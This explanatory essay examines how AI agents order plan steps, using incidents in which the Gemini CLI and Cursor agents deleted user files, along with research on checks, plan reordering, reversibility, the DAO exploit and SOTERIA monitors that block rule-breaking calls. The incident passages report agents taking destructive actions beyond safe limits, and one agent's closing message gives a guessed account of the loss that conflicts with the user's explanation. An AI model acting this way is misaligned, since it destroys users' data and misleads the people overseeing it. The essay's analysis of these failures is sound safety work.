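Almost all of this account comes from Gupta. The AI Incident Database's entry, *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*, lists only one report, a Winbuzzer article that takes its technical explanation from him. The entry also links to his bug report and to what it calls a "purported" record of the session. ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident gives us a glimpse into why developers are still wary of AI coding assistants* describes his GitHub post as "now-deleted". The OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security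 Risks* (2025) doesn't independently confirm the account, because its AI-generated summary conflates the deletion with a security flaw in the same tool.

The agent's closing message, which frontpage reproduces from a Hacker News discussion, isn't good evidence either. In it, the agent blamed a folder command that "likely failed silently" and claimed that the moves sent the files to an unknown location. The first claim is a guess, and the second conflicts with Gupta's explanation that the moves overwrote the files. His explanation is plausible, but it works only if each move replaced an existing file without asking for confirmation, and some file-moving commands ask first or don't overwrite. The public record therefore shows that Gupta reported the loss and offered a coherent explanation, but not that every command behaved as he described.

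Another user reported a similar loss in *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, a post on the forum of the coding tool Cursor. By this one user's account, the agent's script overwrote files during a simple renaming task, and the agent never checked for duplicate target names or compared the number of files before and after. A rename is safe only if the new name is unused, and the first rename to a given name makes every later rename to the same name unsafe. If the agent had listed this precondition, tracing it through the renames would have exposed the conflict before the script ran.

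The damage from a silent failure can sometimes be undone. Fortune (2026) describes a user named Grigorev whose new laptop had a small setup mistake. The mistake caused the automation to treat real resources as safe to delete, and a command meant to clean up duplicates erased his live system. He eventually restored the data with help from Amazon's cloud support. He later wrote that letting the agent both make and execute the changes had removed safety checks that should have prevented the deletion.

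### Checking an action before it runs

Althoubi tested lightweight checks that could turn some silent failures into clean ones. The first experiment used shell commands, the typed instructions an agent gives to an operating system. Althoubi altered 1,986 valid commands to make an equal number of invalid ones in each of four categories: programs that don't exist, malformed syntax, invalid short options and invalid long options. A rule-based checker then tested whether each command had valid syntax, whether the program it named existed and whether that program's help text listed the options.

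The program caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones, typically taking under three milliseconds per command. The syntax and existence tests alone caught half the errors with no false alarms, because two of the four equally large categories consist of exactly the errors these tests detect. All 198 false alarms came from real options that the program had failed to find in the help text. When it stopped judging the most ambiguous kind of option, false alarms fell to 7.0%. Detection didn't change, but the experiment could not have shown a loss because none of the artificial errors involved that kind of option.

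The second experiment covered 640 edits to 224 Python files. Althoubi determined the correct result of each edit in advance, then changed the file, for example by inserting lines above the target. Edits that located their target by line number silently corrupted 99.1% of files after a one-line shift. Edits that quoted the exact text to replace never caused silent errors, but only 17.6% of them succeeded on the changed files. Allowing approximate matches raised the success rate to 97.7%, and the other 2.3% were silent errors. When an edit had several parts, the silent error rate of approximate matching rose to 39%.

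Althoubi also tried a stricter method that makes no edit when a match is weak or when a second match is nearly as good. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials. On disturbed files with a single edit, it succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 98% for approximate matching. The stricter method is worth using when a wrong edit would cause serious problems and a refusal only means trying again.

Outside programming too, changing an earlier step of a plan is safer when later steps identify their targets by content rather than position. Changing a step that adds, removes or renames files can cause a later "delete the first file in the folder" step to delete the wrong file. A step that identifies the file by its checksum fails without deleting anything if that file is gone.

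These checks establish only that an action is possible as written and has a clear target. They would not stop a valid command that deletes the original archive too early. They would probably also have allowed the moves in the Gemini CLI case, since the move program exists and a command can have valid syntax and options even if its destination is missing. Althoubi suggests confirming that a path exists and is writable before a file operation, which would have stopped the first move, but the experiments did not test this check. The experiments also used artificial errors. The only real model output was 42 commands and nine edits, all valid, so the study can't show what share of agents' actual mistakes the checks would catch.

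### Checking the effect afterwards

A postcondition is what must be true after a step if the step worked. In Gupta's account, the agent never checked that the new folder existed. That check would have ended the plan after one harmless failure.

The reverse error can also occur, where a step succeeds but the agent receives an error message. If the agent then repeats the step, a customer may get two messages or pay twice. To prevent this, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) placed a small program between an agent and its tools in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*. After an unclear response, the program checks whether the intended result already exists and repeats the action only if it doesn't. It also labels each request with a key so that services that support such keys can ignore repeats.

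The experiment used a Gemini Flash-Lite model in 300 simulated episodes. In one task, the agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. In the other, it had to record an invoice. The simulation randomly introduced lost responses, delayed updates, partly completed actions and conflicts with other changes. The comparison agent had instructions to retry without checking.

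| Task and fault level | Runs with duplicate effects, no check | Runs with duplicate effects, with check |
|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 20% | 0% |
| Customer, medium | 44% | 16% |
| Customer, high | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice, low | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice, medium | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice, high | 76% | 20% |

Mansoor and colleagues describe the reduction as significant in all six settings, but their p-values for the customer task at low and medium fault levels are 0.0502 and 0.0622, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. With 25 runs per cell, those two results are suggestive at best. The larger reductions are convincing for this simulation, although an agent instructed not to check is a weak baseline.

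In separate runs on the customer task, retrying without a check gave about 58% success and 42% duplicates. Checking without ever retrying gave about 80% success and 20% duplicates. The full method, which checks and then retries if necessary, gave about 72% and 28%. Mansoor and colleagues treat the last two results as comparable. Most of the benefit seems to come from the check, and each retry gives another chance for something to go wrong.

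A postcondition check can itself be wrong. If a successful update takes a few seconds to appear, checking too early will suggest that nothing happened and prompt a duplicate. As with substitutes, a check also protects only what someone has listed. One that checks only that an invoice exists will accept an invoice with the wrong amount. In the experiment, the customer task with the check had a 100% success rate even at the high fault level, where 20% of runs had duplicate effects. Those runs still counted as successes because the formal success condition covers the customer's status and activation time but not the number of messages.

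### How far a plan runs before its first impossible step

Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Executability*, measured how long an agent's actions remain possible. A prefix is the first *k* actions of a run, and it is executable if each of them is possible when its turn comes. An action is possible if the tool exists, the inputs have the right form, any values from earlier steps are available and the preconditions hold. A rule-based scorer replays the run and finds the first action that fails. If this is action F in a run of T actions, the executable share is

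(F − 1) / T

When no action fails, F is set to T + 1 and the share is 1.

In one of their examples, an agent takes three actions. It first tries to delete a contact by phone number, but the tool requires an internal identifier, so it rejects the request and changes nothing. The agent then looks up the identifier and deletes the contact. The task succeeds, but the executable share is zero because the first action was impossible. The scorer gives full credit to any sequence whose actions are all possible, so an agent doesn't have to follow one reference answer.

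The full comparison covered 564 tasks from three benchmarks, with three language models and four agent arrangements, for 6,768 runs. In one arrangement, the agent wrote a plan and followed it without review. In another, a language model first reviewed the plan for missing tools, wrong inputs, unavailable values and false preconditions, and the planner could revise it. This review resembles the tracing procedure described above. The results below are for 200 tasks from BFCL, a benchmark that requires agents to combine several software functions.

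| Model | No impossible action, unreviewed plan | No impossible action, reviewed plan | Task success, unreviewed plan | Task success, reviewed plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| GPT-4.1 | 35% | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5% | 88% | 74% | 79% |

With Llama 4 Maverick and an unreviewed plan, 190 of the 200 runs included an impossible action, and 138 of those still succeeded. The other ten runs all succeeded, so 93% of the successful runs included an impossible action. In these tests, the agent could usually recover from a missing precondition. That should not reassure someone whose tools fail silently, or whose plan deletes something before the agent discovers the problem.

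Reviewing the plan also greatly reduced impossible actions on ToolSandbox, a benchmark in which actions change a simulated environment. But with GPT-5.4, task success was 63% with review and 69% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Review did not consistently improve results on airline and retail customer-service tasks. In a separate comparison on those tasks with GPT-5.4, it raised the share of runs without an impossible action by 0.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.8 to 3.0. Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that customers' replies may make an advance plan outdated, though they did not test this explanation. Review also gives the agent extra computation, so finding broken dependencies may not explain all of the large gains on BFCL.

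Rezaeian and colleagues warn that an executable run can still be wrong or unsafe, and the archive plan with a bad copy is an example. The approved plan fails at its second step, while the order that deletes before checking fails at its third, after the archive is gone. The second order scores higher because it gets further before its first impossible step.

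## Which reorderings leave the result the same

A swap keeps every step of the plan, but it can still go wrong in two ways. A step may run when a fact it needs is false, or two steps may change the same fact in the opposite order and leave it with a different value. A short test rules out both. Suppose a valid plan contains step *a* followed immediately by step *b*. As far as the listed facts go, swapping them is harmless if:

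- *a* adds nothing that *b* needs: Add(a) ∩ Pre(b) = ∅
- *b* deletes nothing that *a* needs: Del(b) ∩ Pre(a) = ∅
- neither deletes what the other adds: Del(a) ∩ Add(b) = ∅ and Del(b) ∩ Add(a) = ∅

The proof takes a few lines. Let *s* be the state before *a*. In the original plan, the preconditions of *b* hold after *a*. Since *a* adds none of them, they already held in *s*, so *b* can go first. Since *b* deletes nothing that *a* needs, *a* can go second. In the original order, the two steps produce the state

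(((s ∖ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a)) ∖ Del(b)) ∪ Add(b)

Because *b* deletes nothing that *a* adds, this equals

(s ∖ (Del(a) ∪ Del(b))) ∪ Add(a) ∪ Add(b)

The swapped order reduces to the same expression because *a* deletes nothing that *b* adds. The rest of the plan therefore starts from the same state and runs as before.

The test doesn't check whether *a* deletes something *b* needs, because then *b* could not have followed *a* in a valid plan. It rejects some harmless swaps. For example, if one step creates a folder and the next moves a file into it, the test rejects the swap even when the folder already exists and the first step changes nothing.

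### Applying the test to the archive plan

The conditions refer only to the steps, not to the current state, so an approver can test each of the archive plan's ten pairs of steps once and keep the results. Three pairs fail, and all of them include the copying step. The check and the catalogue update both need the copy to exist, and the deletion removes the original that the copying step reads. The other seven pairs pass, including the check and the deletion, although deleting before checking can lose the archive.

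The proof is still correct, but it covers only the listed facts. The check adds no fact that the deletion needs, and the notation omits the check's purpose, which is to stop the plan when the copy is bad.

Swapping a step with a check therefore needs a separate test, which compares the two orders on a run where the check fails. If the approved plan puts the check before step *b*, it stops without doing *b*, while the swapped plan does *b* and then stops. The swap is acceptable only if the effects of *b* are tolerable on a failed run or someone can undo them. An early notice to users passes this test because the company can send a correction. Moving a step from before a check to after it has the opposite risk, since the step won't happen if the check fails. For example, a temporary password would stay valid if the step that cancels it came after the failed check.

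Whether a swap passes the test also depends on how a check works. If the archive's check compared the copy with the original instead of a stored checksum, "original exists" would be one of its preconditions, and moving the deletion ahead of it would fail the test. Storing a checksum is good practice, but it removes the only listed fact that would have blocked the swap.

Listing "copy verified" as a precondition of the deletion would also make the test reject the swap, but the precondition protects the archive only if the executor enforces it.

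### Moving a step further than one place

Moving a step several places is equivalent to swapping it with each neighbour in turn. If every reversed pair passes the test, each intermediate order is valid and the final order leads to the same state as the original. Moving the notice to the front of the archive plan reverses four pairs, and all four pass.

The test allows 30 of the 120 possible orders of the five steps, because the copying step must come before the check, the deletion and the catalogue update, while the notice can go anywhere. All 30 end in the same state when the copy is good, but in 15 of them the deletion comes before the check. Adding "copy verified" to the deletion's preconditions removes exactly those 15.

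A failed swap along the way doesn't prove that the final order is bad. Noor and Siddiqui (2026), in *Improving Plan Execution Flexibility using Block-Substitution*, give an example with a lift that starts on floor 3. The plan has nine steps:

1. The lift goes down to floor 2.
2. In four steps, it picks up a passenger there, goes up to floor 3, lets the passenger out and returns to floor 2.
3. In another four steps, it goes down to floor 1, picks up a second passenger, goes up to floor 2 and lets that passenger out.

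All eight neighbouring swaps fail the test because each step either needs the lift where the previous step left it or moves the lift away from where the previous step used it. But both four-step trips begin and end with the lift at floor 2, so the executor can serve the second passenger first and reach the same final state. Someone who tried only neighbouring swaps would miss this reordering. When a swap fails, the approver should run the complete new order through the model before rejecting it.

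### Removing constraints and rearranging freely

A partially ordered plan requires some steps to come before others and permits every order that respects those constraints. It is valid if all the orders it permits are valid. *Computational Aspects of Reordering Plans* (Bäckström, 2011; first published in 1998) distinguishes two ways of changing such a plan. Deordering only removes constraints, while reordering may also add or reverse them, as long as the new plan is valid.

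Bäckström illustrates the difference with nine steps for assembling a toy car, which take 29 units of time when carried out one at a time. Deordering lets some steps overlap and reduces this to 25. Reordering reduces it to 16, by Bäckström's figures, because the factory can mount the top while it prepares the tyres. (The listed durations seem to imply 18, since the five steps that move the chassis or mount parts on it cannot overlap and take 18 units in total.) Deordering can't achieve this saving because the original plan mounts the wheels before the top, the two steps can't overlap, and removing constraints never reverses the order of two steps.

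According to Bäckström, deordering is harmless for scheduling because any timetable that suited the old plan also suits the new one, whereas reordering may rule out every timetable that worked before. An approver can't rely on this, because deordering still allows the approved order but also lets the executor choose others. Removing every unnecessary constraint from the archive plan leaves three constraints and permits all 30 orders, so approving the deordered plan means accepting the 15 in which deletion comes before the check.

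Bäckström also showed that some problems of finding the best version of a plan are NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the plan's size.

| Goal | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Remove constraints until no more can go | polynomial, if testing validity is |
| Find the deordering with the fewest constraints | NP-hard |
| Find the reordering with the fewest constraints | NP-hard |
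| Find the fastest deordering | NP-hard in general, polynomial for a common class of plans |
| Find the fastest reordering | NP-hard, even under severe restrictions |

The easy method removes unneeded constraints one at a time until every remaining one is necessary. This may not leave the smallest possible number, because removing one constraint can make another necessary. Finding the smallest number is hard. Suppose the last step needs fifty facts and many earlier steps each supply a few of them. Only the steps chosen to supply those facts have to come before the last step, so the program must find the smallest group of steps that covers all fifty. This is the minimum set cover problem, which is NP-hard, and Bäckström proved that even getting within a constant factor of the best answer is hard under a standard assumption.

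An approver judging one proposed order doesn't face this difficulty, because a program can start from the initial state, apply each step in turn, and report the first false precondition or unmet goal.

Removing a step can make the problem hard again. *Eliminating Redundant Actions in Partially Ordered Plans* (Olz and Bercher, 2019) considers whether a plan can still work after one given step is removed, with constraints added if needed. Deciding this is NP-complete, although it is easy for a fixed sequence. In the paper's example, the remaining steps fail in the order a1, a2, a3, a4 but succeed in the order a1, a2, a4, a3. A plan that seems broken by a removal may therefore only need its steps reordered.

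### Four methods for finding other valid orders

Explanation-based ordering keeps a constraint only if it can give a reason for it. The method works through a valid sequence as follows:

1. Add dummy first and last steps for the initial facts and the goal, as for causal-link distance.
2. For each fact a step needs, draw a causal link from the earliest step that can supply it without a later step deleting it in between.
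3. If another step deletes that fact, keep that step before the supplier or after the user, whichever matches the original sequence.
4. Drop all other constraints.

In the archive plan, this method draws links from the copy to the check and to the catalogue update. It also keeps the deletion after the copy, because the deletion removes the original that the copy needs. The swap test found the same three constraints. The method runs in polynomial time but never reverses a pair of steps.

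The MaxSAT method, which Muise and colleagues published in 2016, searches for the reordering with the fewest ordering constraints. It turns the plan into a large set of true-or-false statements, such as "the copy comes before the check" and "the copy supplies this fact to the check". The order must not contain a loop, every needed fact must have a supplier, and no step may delete a fact between its supplier and its user. Each ordering constraint adds a small penalty, and a solver looks for the lowest total penalty that these rules allow.

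Each action in the plan also carries a penalty larger than the total penalty for all possible ordering constraints, so the solver drops any step that isn't needed to reach the goal in the model. If the archive plan's goal were "a copy" instead of "a verified copy", the method would remove the check. A later extension by Waters and colleagues can also change which objects a step uses, such as the lift that carries a passenger.

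Block deordering groups steps into blocks that the executor must finish without interleaving steps from other blocks. It starts from the result of explanation-based ordering and treats each step as a block. It then takes one remaining constraint at a time and tries to build a larger block that makes the constraint unnecessary. In the lift example, the second trip needs the lift at floor 2, and the return at the end of the first trip puts it there. If each trip becomes a block, both can rely on the lift's first move down to put it at floor 2, so the trips no longer need a fixed order. After removing a constraint, the method goes through the remaining ones again from the beginning, and it stops when it can't remove any more.

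Block substitution replaces a block with different steps. A planner proposes a new block, and the program finds a supplier for each fact the new block needs. It then checks that the new block supplies every fact that later steps got from the old one. If the new block deletes a fact that another step needs, or another step deletes a fact that the new block needs, the program adds a constraint or tries replacing the conflicting block. If neither resolves the conflict, it rejects the substitution.

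Suppose the building in the lift example has a second lift waiting on floor 1. Block substitution can use it for the second passenger, so the two trips no longer depend on each other. The first lift then no longer has to return to floor 2, and the plan shrinks from nine steps to seven.

### How the methods compare

Researchers compare these methods by flexibility, the share of step pairs that the plan leaves unordered. A fixed sequence scores 0, and a plan with no constraints scores 1. The deordered archive plan scores 0.7, because seven of its ten pairs are unordered. Requiring "copy verified" before the deletion excludes every order that deletes before checking, and it lowers the score only to 0.6.

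Noor and Siddiqui (2024 preprint) tested 3,826 plans from 32 kinds of planning problem. *Execution Flexibility in Automated Planning* (Islam, Noor and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on 3,345 plans from 46 kinds. The table gives the mean flexibility and the share of plans for which each method returned a result.

| Method | Noor and Siddiqui | Islam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation-based ordering | 0.20 (all plans) | 0.247 (all plans) |
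| MaxSAT | 0.23 (86%) | 0.247 (81.4%) |
| MaxSAT with changed objects | 0.25 (54%) | 0.249 (47.8%) |
| Block deordering | not tested alone | 0.339 (all plans) |
| Block deordering and substitution | 0.32 (all plans) | 0.341 (all plans) |

Block deordering produced most of the gain in Noor and Siddiqui's tests. Substituting single steps first raised the mean from 0.200 to 0.213, block deordering then raised it to 0.323, and a second round of substitution added only 0.002. Each round of substitution improved about 11% of the plans, while block deordering improved about 60%. Substitution helps mainly when the problem has spare resources, such as a second lift.

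Results also vary widely between problems, which averages don't show. On 20 plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms, block deordering raised flexibility from 0.02 to 0.71, probably because each round trip can become a block. On some other kinds of problem, it had no effect.

The speed results are less consistent. MaxSAT was slower in Noor and Siddiqui's tests, taking 242 seconds per plan on average, while block substitution took 106. Islam and colleagues report that MaxSAT was faster, taking 29 seconds, while block substitution took 47.

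The scores also favour the block methods in two ways. When MaxSAT returned no result, both studies gave it the score from explanation-based ordering, which is reasonable for someone with limited time but lowers MaxSAT's average. The flexibility score also counts steps in two unordered blocks as unordered, although the executor can't interleave them. Block deordering raises the lift plan's score from 0 to 0.44, because 16 of its 36 pairs of steps become unordered. But the plan allows only two orders, one for each choice of who travels first. If the steps of the two trips could mix freely, there would be 70. The second comparison isn't independent evidence, because Noor and Siddiqui worked on it and also devised block substitution. The results support using block deordering to find alternatives, but the scores overstate how much freedom it gives an executor.

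### What the guarantee covers

All four methods guarantee that every permitted order can be carried out and reaches the goal, provided the model is correct and nothing else changes the facts between steps. But not all of them guarantee the same final state. Bäckström gives a three-step plan in which two steps set the same fact, which the goal doesn't include, to opposite values. Every permitted order is valid, but the fact ends up true in some and false in others. For example, if one step locks the new storage and another unlocks it, a program could swap them and leave private files open. The swap test would reject this change because one step deletes what the other adds.

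Plans that reach the same goal can still differ in cost. Reordering the same actions doesn't change the sum of their listed costs, but it can change how long the company rents two sets of storage. Block substitution accepts only replacements that don't raise the plan's listed cost, but the list may leave something out. In the lift example, it might not account for the second lift being reserved for emergencies.

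The states in between can matter even when the final state is the same. The archive plan shows how much an approver still has to add. Suppose the company wants to delete the original only after checking the copy, never point readers to a missing or unchecked file, and announce the move only after updating the catalogue. Of the 30 orders with the same final state, only two meet all these conditions:

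- copy, check, catalogue update, deletion, notice
- copy, check, catalogue update, notice, deletion

The approved order isn't one of them, because it leaves the catalogue pointing to a deleted file for a time.

### Swapping small movements

Physical movements allow a different kind of guarantee. The order of two movements may matter, but if the movements are small, one can often prove that the difference is much smaller. Suppose a robot faces east and has to drive forward *h* metres and turn left by *h* radians, where one radian is about 57°. If it drives first, it ends at the point (h, 0). If it turns first, it ends at (h cos h, h sin h). It faces the same way in both cases, and the distance between the two end points is

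2h sin(h/2) ≤ h²

With *h* = 0.1, the robot drives 10 cm and turns about 6°, and swapping the movements shifts its final position by about 1 cm. With *h* = 0.01, it drives 1 cm and the shift is about 0.1 mm, so making the movements ten times smaller makes the shift a hundred times smaller.

The same holds for smooth movements in general. Let f(x) and g(x) be the velocities that two controls produce at position x, and let each control act for a short time *h*. To first order, both sequences move the robot by h f(x) + h g(x), so these terms cancel when one compares the end points. The difference between using f first and using g first is

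h² [g′(x) f(x) − f′(x) g(x)] + terms of order h³

where f′ and g′ describe how each velocity changes with position. If both velocities are the same everywhere, as for two straight slides across a flat floor, the difference is exactly zero.

The driving robot has a useful bound that the archive plan lacked. Its outcome changes by at most K times the number of reversed pairs. If the plan has ten drives and ten turns of size 0.1, each reversed pair shifts the final position by at most 1 cm. This limit holds for every intermediate order, because the robot faces the same direction whichever step of the pair comes first, so its later movements are unaffected. These shifts can add up. Doing all the drives before the turns, instead of after them, reverses 100 pairs, so the bound is 1 m, and the actual difference is about 96 cm.

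Swapping two large movements can give a very different result. If a camera points east, a quarter turn about the vertical axis points it north, and a quarter turn about the east–west axis then points it straight up. If the turn about the east–west axis comes first, it only rolls the camera, which still points east, and the turn about the vertical axis then points it north. The two final orientations differ by a turn of 120°. With turns of 1°, they would differ by about 0.017°.

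Even a provably small shift can matter if the robot is working 5 mm from the edge of a table, so the approver has to compare the bound with the space available. The bound also depends on being able to make the movements smaller, which is possible when a robot can drive a tenth as far but not when the step is deleting the only good version of a file.

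## Moving an irreversible step ahead of its check

If the executor deletes the original too early, the damage depends on whether anyone can restore the archive. Planning researchers define undoing an action in several exact ways, and an ordinary command may count as reversible under one definition but not another.

### Reverse plans and dead ends

Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, call an action reversible if other actions can restore exactly the state that came before it. A sequence π is a reverse plan for action *a* over a set of states S if, for every state *s* in S where *a* is applicable, π is applicable after *a* and

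π[a[s]] = s

Here a[s] is the state after *a* runs, and π[a[s]] is the state after π then runs. The strictest version requires one reverse plan to work from every state, while weaker versions require this only for some states, such as those that meet a stated condition. A reverse plan with a single action is an inverse action.

One of their examples has a single fact and two actions. The first action requires the fact and deletes it, and the second requires nothing and adds it. Suppose the fact is that a reader has access to a folder, so the first action revokes access and the second grants it. Granting access always undoes revoking it, because the reader must have had access before it was revoked. But revoking doesn't always undo granting, because the reader may already have had access before the grant. In that case the grant changed nothing, and an executor that later tries to undo it by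 revoking access removes access that the reader had before the plan began.

None of the archive plan's five actions restores the original. If the company also had a command that copies the archive back to the old storage, the deletion would have a reverse plan, but only from states in which the copy matches the original. The executor can use the check to determine whether it is in such a state.

A dead end is a state from which no sequence of actions reaches the goal. An irreversible action doesn't always lead to one. Nobody can unsend the notice to users, for example, but the rest of the plan can still succeed. Hoffmann (2005), in *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works*, calls a planning problem "harmless" when some steps have no direct way back but the goal can still be reached from every reachable state. Deleting the original is harmless in this sense when the copy is good. When the copy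 is bad, deleting the original creates a dead end, because the goal requires a verified copy, only a matching copy can pass the check, and nobody can make a matching copy without the original.

Many planners look for dead ends with a quick test that ignores everything actions delete. If the goal is out of reach even then, the state is a dead end. The test would detect the archive's dead end, because no action adds the original back. It can miss a dead end in which something runs out. For example, if two remaining steps each need the same single-use password, the test ignores that the first step uses it up. Hoffmann found that an idealised version of the test misses no dead ends in 24 of 30 standard kinds of planning problem. But a planner can test only the states in its model, and in the archive plan's model every copy matches, so the dangerous state never appears.

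### What it costs to undo an uncertain action

A model can include the bad copy only if it allows an action more than one possible result. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) builds on two definitions of reversibility for such actions. An action is weakly reversible if, after each possible result, at least one course of events leads back to the earlier state. It is strongly reversible if the agent has a policy (instructions for what to do in each state) that always leads back eventually. The eventual return depends on a fairness assumption, that an action repeated forever produces each of its possible results infinitely often.

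Canonaco and colleagues also consider the cost of restoring an earlier state. In their example, a shopping agent orders an item that is in its cart. Every action has a cost of 1, except returning a shipped item, which has a cost of 10. To restore the state before the order, the agent has to get rid of the order, search for the item again and put it back in the cart.

| Situation after ordering | Way back to the full cart | Cost |
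|---|---|---|
| Not yet shipped | cancel, search, add to cart | 3 |
| Shipped | return, search, add to cart | 12 |
| Shipped, and the item becomes unavailable *m* times before the agent can add it | return, then search and try to add it *m* + 1 times | 12 + 2*m* |

The order is strongly reversible, because repeated attempts eventually succeed, but no fixed budget covers every case. By contrast, undoing the earlier step of adding the item to the cart never costs more than 1. The average cost of undoing a shipped order can still be modest, even though the worst case has no limit. If half of all attempts to add the item fail, the agent fails once on average before succeeding, and the average cost is 14. Canonaco and colleagues don't calculate averages, because their models contain no probabilities.

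They prove that guaranteed reversal has a finite worst-case cost exactly when the undo policy can never loop. They also prove when two undo policies for different starting states can be combined without costing more than the more expensive one. Neither policy may act in a state that the other is meant to restore, and for guaranteed reversal, they may not both specify an action for the same state.

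Another result, from earlier work by Med and colleagues, applies to the archive plan's catalogue update. If an action changes something that its precondition doesn't fix, no single policy is guaranteed to undo it from every starting state. The catalogue update requires only that the copy exists, and it overwrites whatever location the catalogue held before. Pointing the catalogue back to the original is therefore correct only if it pointed there before the update. An executor can avoid this problem by recording the old location first.

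Canonaco and colleagues applied their methods to 1,871 actions from 20 kinds of planning problem. They found a possible way back for 900 actions and proved 158 irreversible from every state, while 813 (43%) remained unclassified. Of the 900, 383 had a guaranteed way back with a finite worst-case cost. For another 506, the policy they found could loop, but 504 of these came from one kind of problem about air travel. Their search used only actions that stay within the facts named in the precondition, so a lower-cost or loop-free way back might exist. With so many actions unclassified, an approver who allowed only those with a proven undo would refuse many that are easy to reverse.

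### Why the check has to come first

A check can prevent a loss only if the executor would act differently after a bad result and is still able to. Once the original is deleted, the executor can no longer make a new copy from the original if the check fails.

Suppose one copy in a hundred is bad, the archive is worth €1,000,000, and the check misses 5% of bad copies.

| Order | The company loses the archive if | Expected loss |
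|---|---|---|
| Check, then delete | the copy is bad and the check misses it | 0.01 × 0.05 × €1,000,000 = €500 |
| Delete, then check | the copy is bad | 0.01 × €1,000,000 = €10,000 |

Both plans contain the same five actions, and the check is equally accurate in both. (The €500 covers one attempt. If the company makes a new copy after every failed check, the new copy can also be bad and slip through, which raises the total to about €505.)

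The check is therefore worth €9,500 when it comes first. In general, if *p* is the probability of a bad copy, *d* the share of bad copies that the check catches, and *L* the loss, a check before the deletion saves

p × d × L

A check run an hour after the deletion prevents none of this loss, even if it catches every bad copy. If the executor ran a quick comparison of a few files before the deletion, the expected loss would fall to €4,000, even though that comparison catches only 60% of bad copies.

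The executor wants to delete first because the old storage is nearly full and the check takes an hour. By the same figures, deleting first saves money on average only if an hour of failing programs would cost more than €9,500. Even then, the approver should ask whether the executor could free space by removing something less valuable.

### The DAO

A well-known theft depended on the order of two statements in a program. The DAO was an investment fund in the form of a contract, a program on the Ethereum blockchain that holds and transfers money. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2017 report of investigation on The DAO gives the sums. The fund sold tokens for about 12 million ether, Ethereum's currency, worth about $150 million when sales closed. On 17 June 2016, an attacker began moving ether out and took about 3.6 million, or $45 million at the same price.

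The contract limited each member's withdrawals by recording a balance. Reduced to its essentials, the vulnerable code did the following:

1. Read the caller's balance.
2. Send that amount to the caller.
3. Set the caller's balance to zero.

The safe version swaps the last two statements:

1. Read the caller's balance.
2. Set the caller's balance to zero.
3. Send the amount from the first statement to the caller.

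On Ethereum, the caller can be a program, and receiving money can make that program run. The attacker's program responded to a payment by requesting another withdrawal before the first had finished. Suppose the attacker has a balance of 100 ether and repeats the call once.

| Event | Send first | Update first |
|---|---|---|
| First call reads the balance | 100 | 100 |
| First call runs its next statement | sends 100, balance still 100 | sets the balance to 0 |
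| First payment arrives and the attacker calls again | second call reads 100 and sends another 100 | second call reads 0 and sends nothing |
| Both calls finish | attacker has 200 | attacker has 100 |

The attacker could take another 100 ether with each additional call. The real, longer function moved a departing member's share into a new fund, then sent a small reward payment, and only then set the balance to zero. The reward payment let the attacker's program call the function again, and each repeated call moved the full share once more.

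The swap test from the previous section would have found no difference between these two orders, because sending an amount the program has already read and setting a balance to zero appear unrelated. The listed effects of "send" leave out that it lets someone else's program run in the middle of the plan.

In the safe order, the balance goes to zero before the payment, so a member whose payment fails would lose the claim without getting the money. The contract therefore has to cancel the whole transaction when a payment fails, which restores the balance.

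### Writing the order as a rule

An approver can protect a required order by stating it separately from the plan, as a rule that every version of the plan must obey. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, do this for agents that use language models. One of their rules comes from an airline's policy that an agent may cancel a booking only if the passenger hasn't yet flown any part of it. In slightly simplified notation, it is

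∀ c : Cancel. ∃ c′ : NoneFlown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.booking = c.booking ∧ c′.result = true

Every cancellation must come after a check of the same booking that confirmed no flight had been flown.

| Condition left out | What the rule would then allow |
|---|---|
| The check comes earlier | cancelling first and checking afterwards |
| The booking is the same | checking one booking and cancelling another |
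| The result is true | finding that the passenger has already flown, then cancelling anyway |

The equivalent rule for the archive is that the executor can delete an original only after a copy of it has passed the check. This rule blocks the dangerous swap but still allows the executor to update the catalogue before the deletion.

SOTERIA can enforce such rules before execution. A language model writes a plan with branches, and an automated verifier, Dafny, examines every path through it, logging the calls on each. In one example, the plan looks up a booking and cancels it if the customer made it within the last 24 hours. Dafny rejects this plan because the log contains a cancellation but no check for flights already flown. The model receives an explanation and can try again, up to eight times in the main experiments.

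During execution, a monitor checks whether each proposed call, combined with the calls so far, would break a rule. If so, it blocks the call before it runs, and the agent can consult the plan for another way forward. He and colleagues also describe a stricter mode that permits only the calls the verified plan allows next. It would stop an agent from looking up a second booking for the same customer, even though a lookup changes nothing. In the archive case, it would block both the useful reordering and the dangerous one.

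Rules about what must happen after an action are harder to enforce one call at a time. In some tasks, an agent has to read a file back after writing it, but when the agent proposes to write, no monitor can determine whether it will later read the file. SOTERIA checks the plan for the second step and tests again at the end of the task, which is too late if the action was irreversible.

### How well enforcement works

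He and colleagues tested the system on 207 tasks: 50 from an airline, 114 from a shop, and 43 that involved files, documents and commands. They counted a task as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule. They compared the system with an agent that had no enforcement and with three existing enforcement systems. The table gives the results for the airline tasks.

| Model | No enforcement | Best comparison method | SOTERIA |
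|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34% | 50% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28% | 36% | 62% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 30% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% | 56% | 88% |

SOTERIA had no violations on any task with any model. This is less surprising given that its monitor blocks violations of the same rules the researchers used for scoring. They also corrected wrong rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. The results are good evidence that the monitor enforces its rules, but they can't show that the rules are complete.

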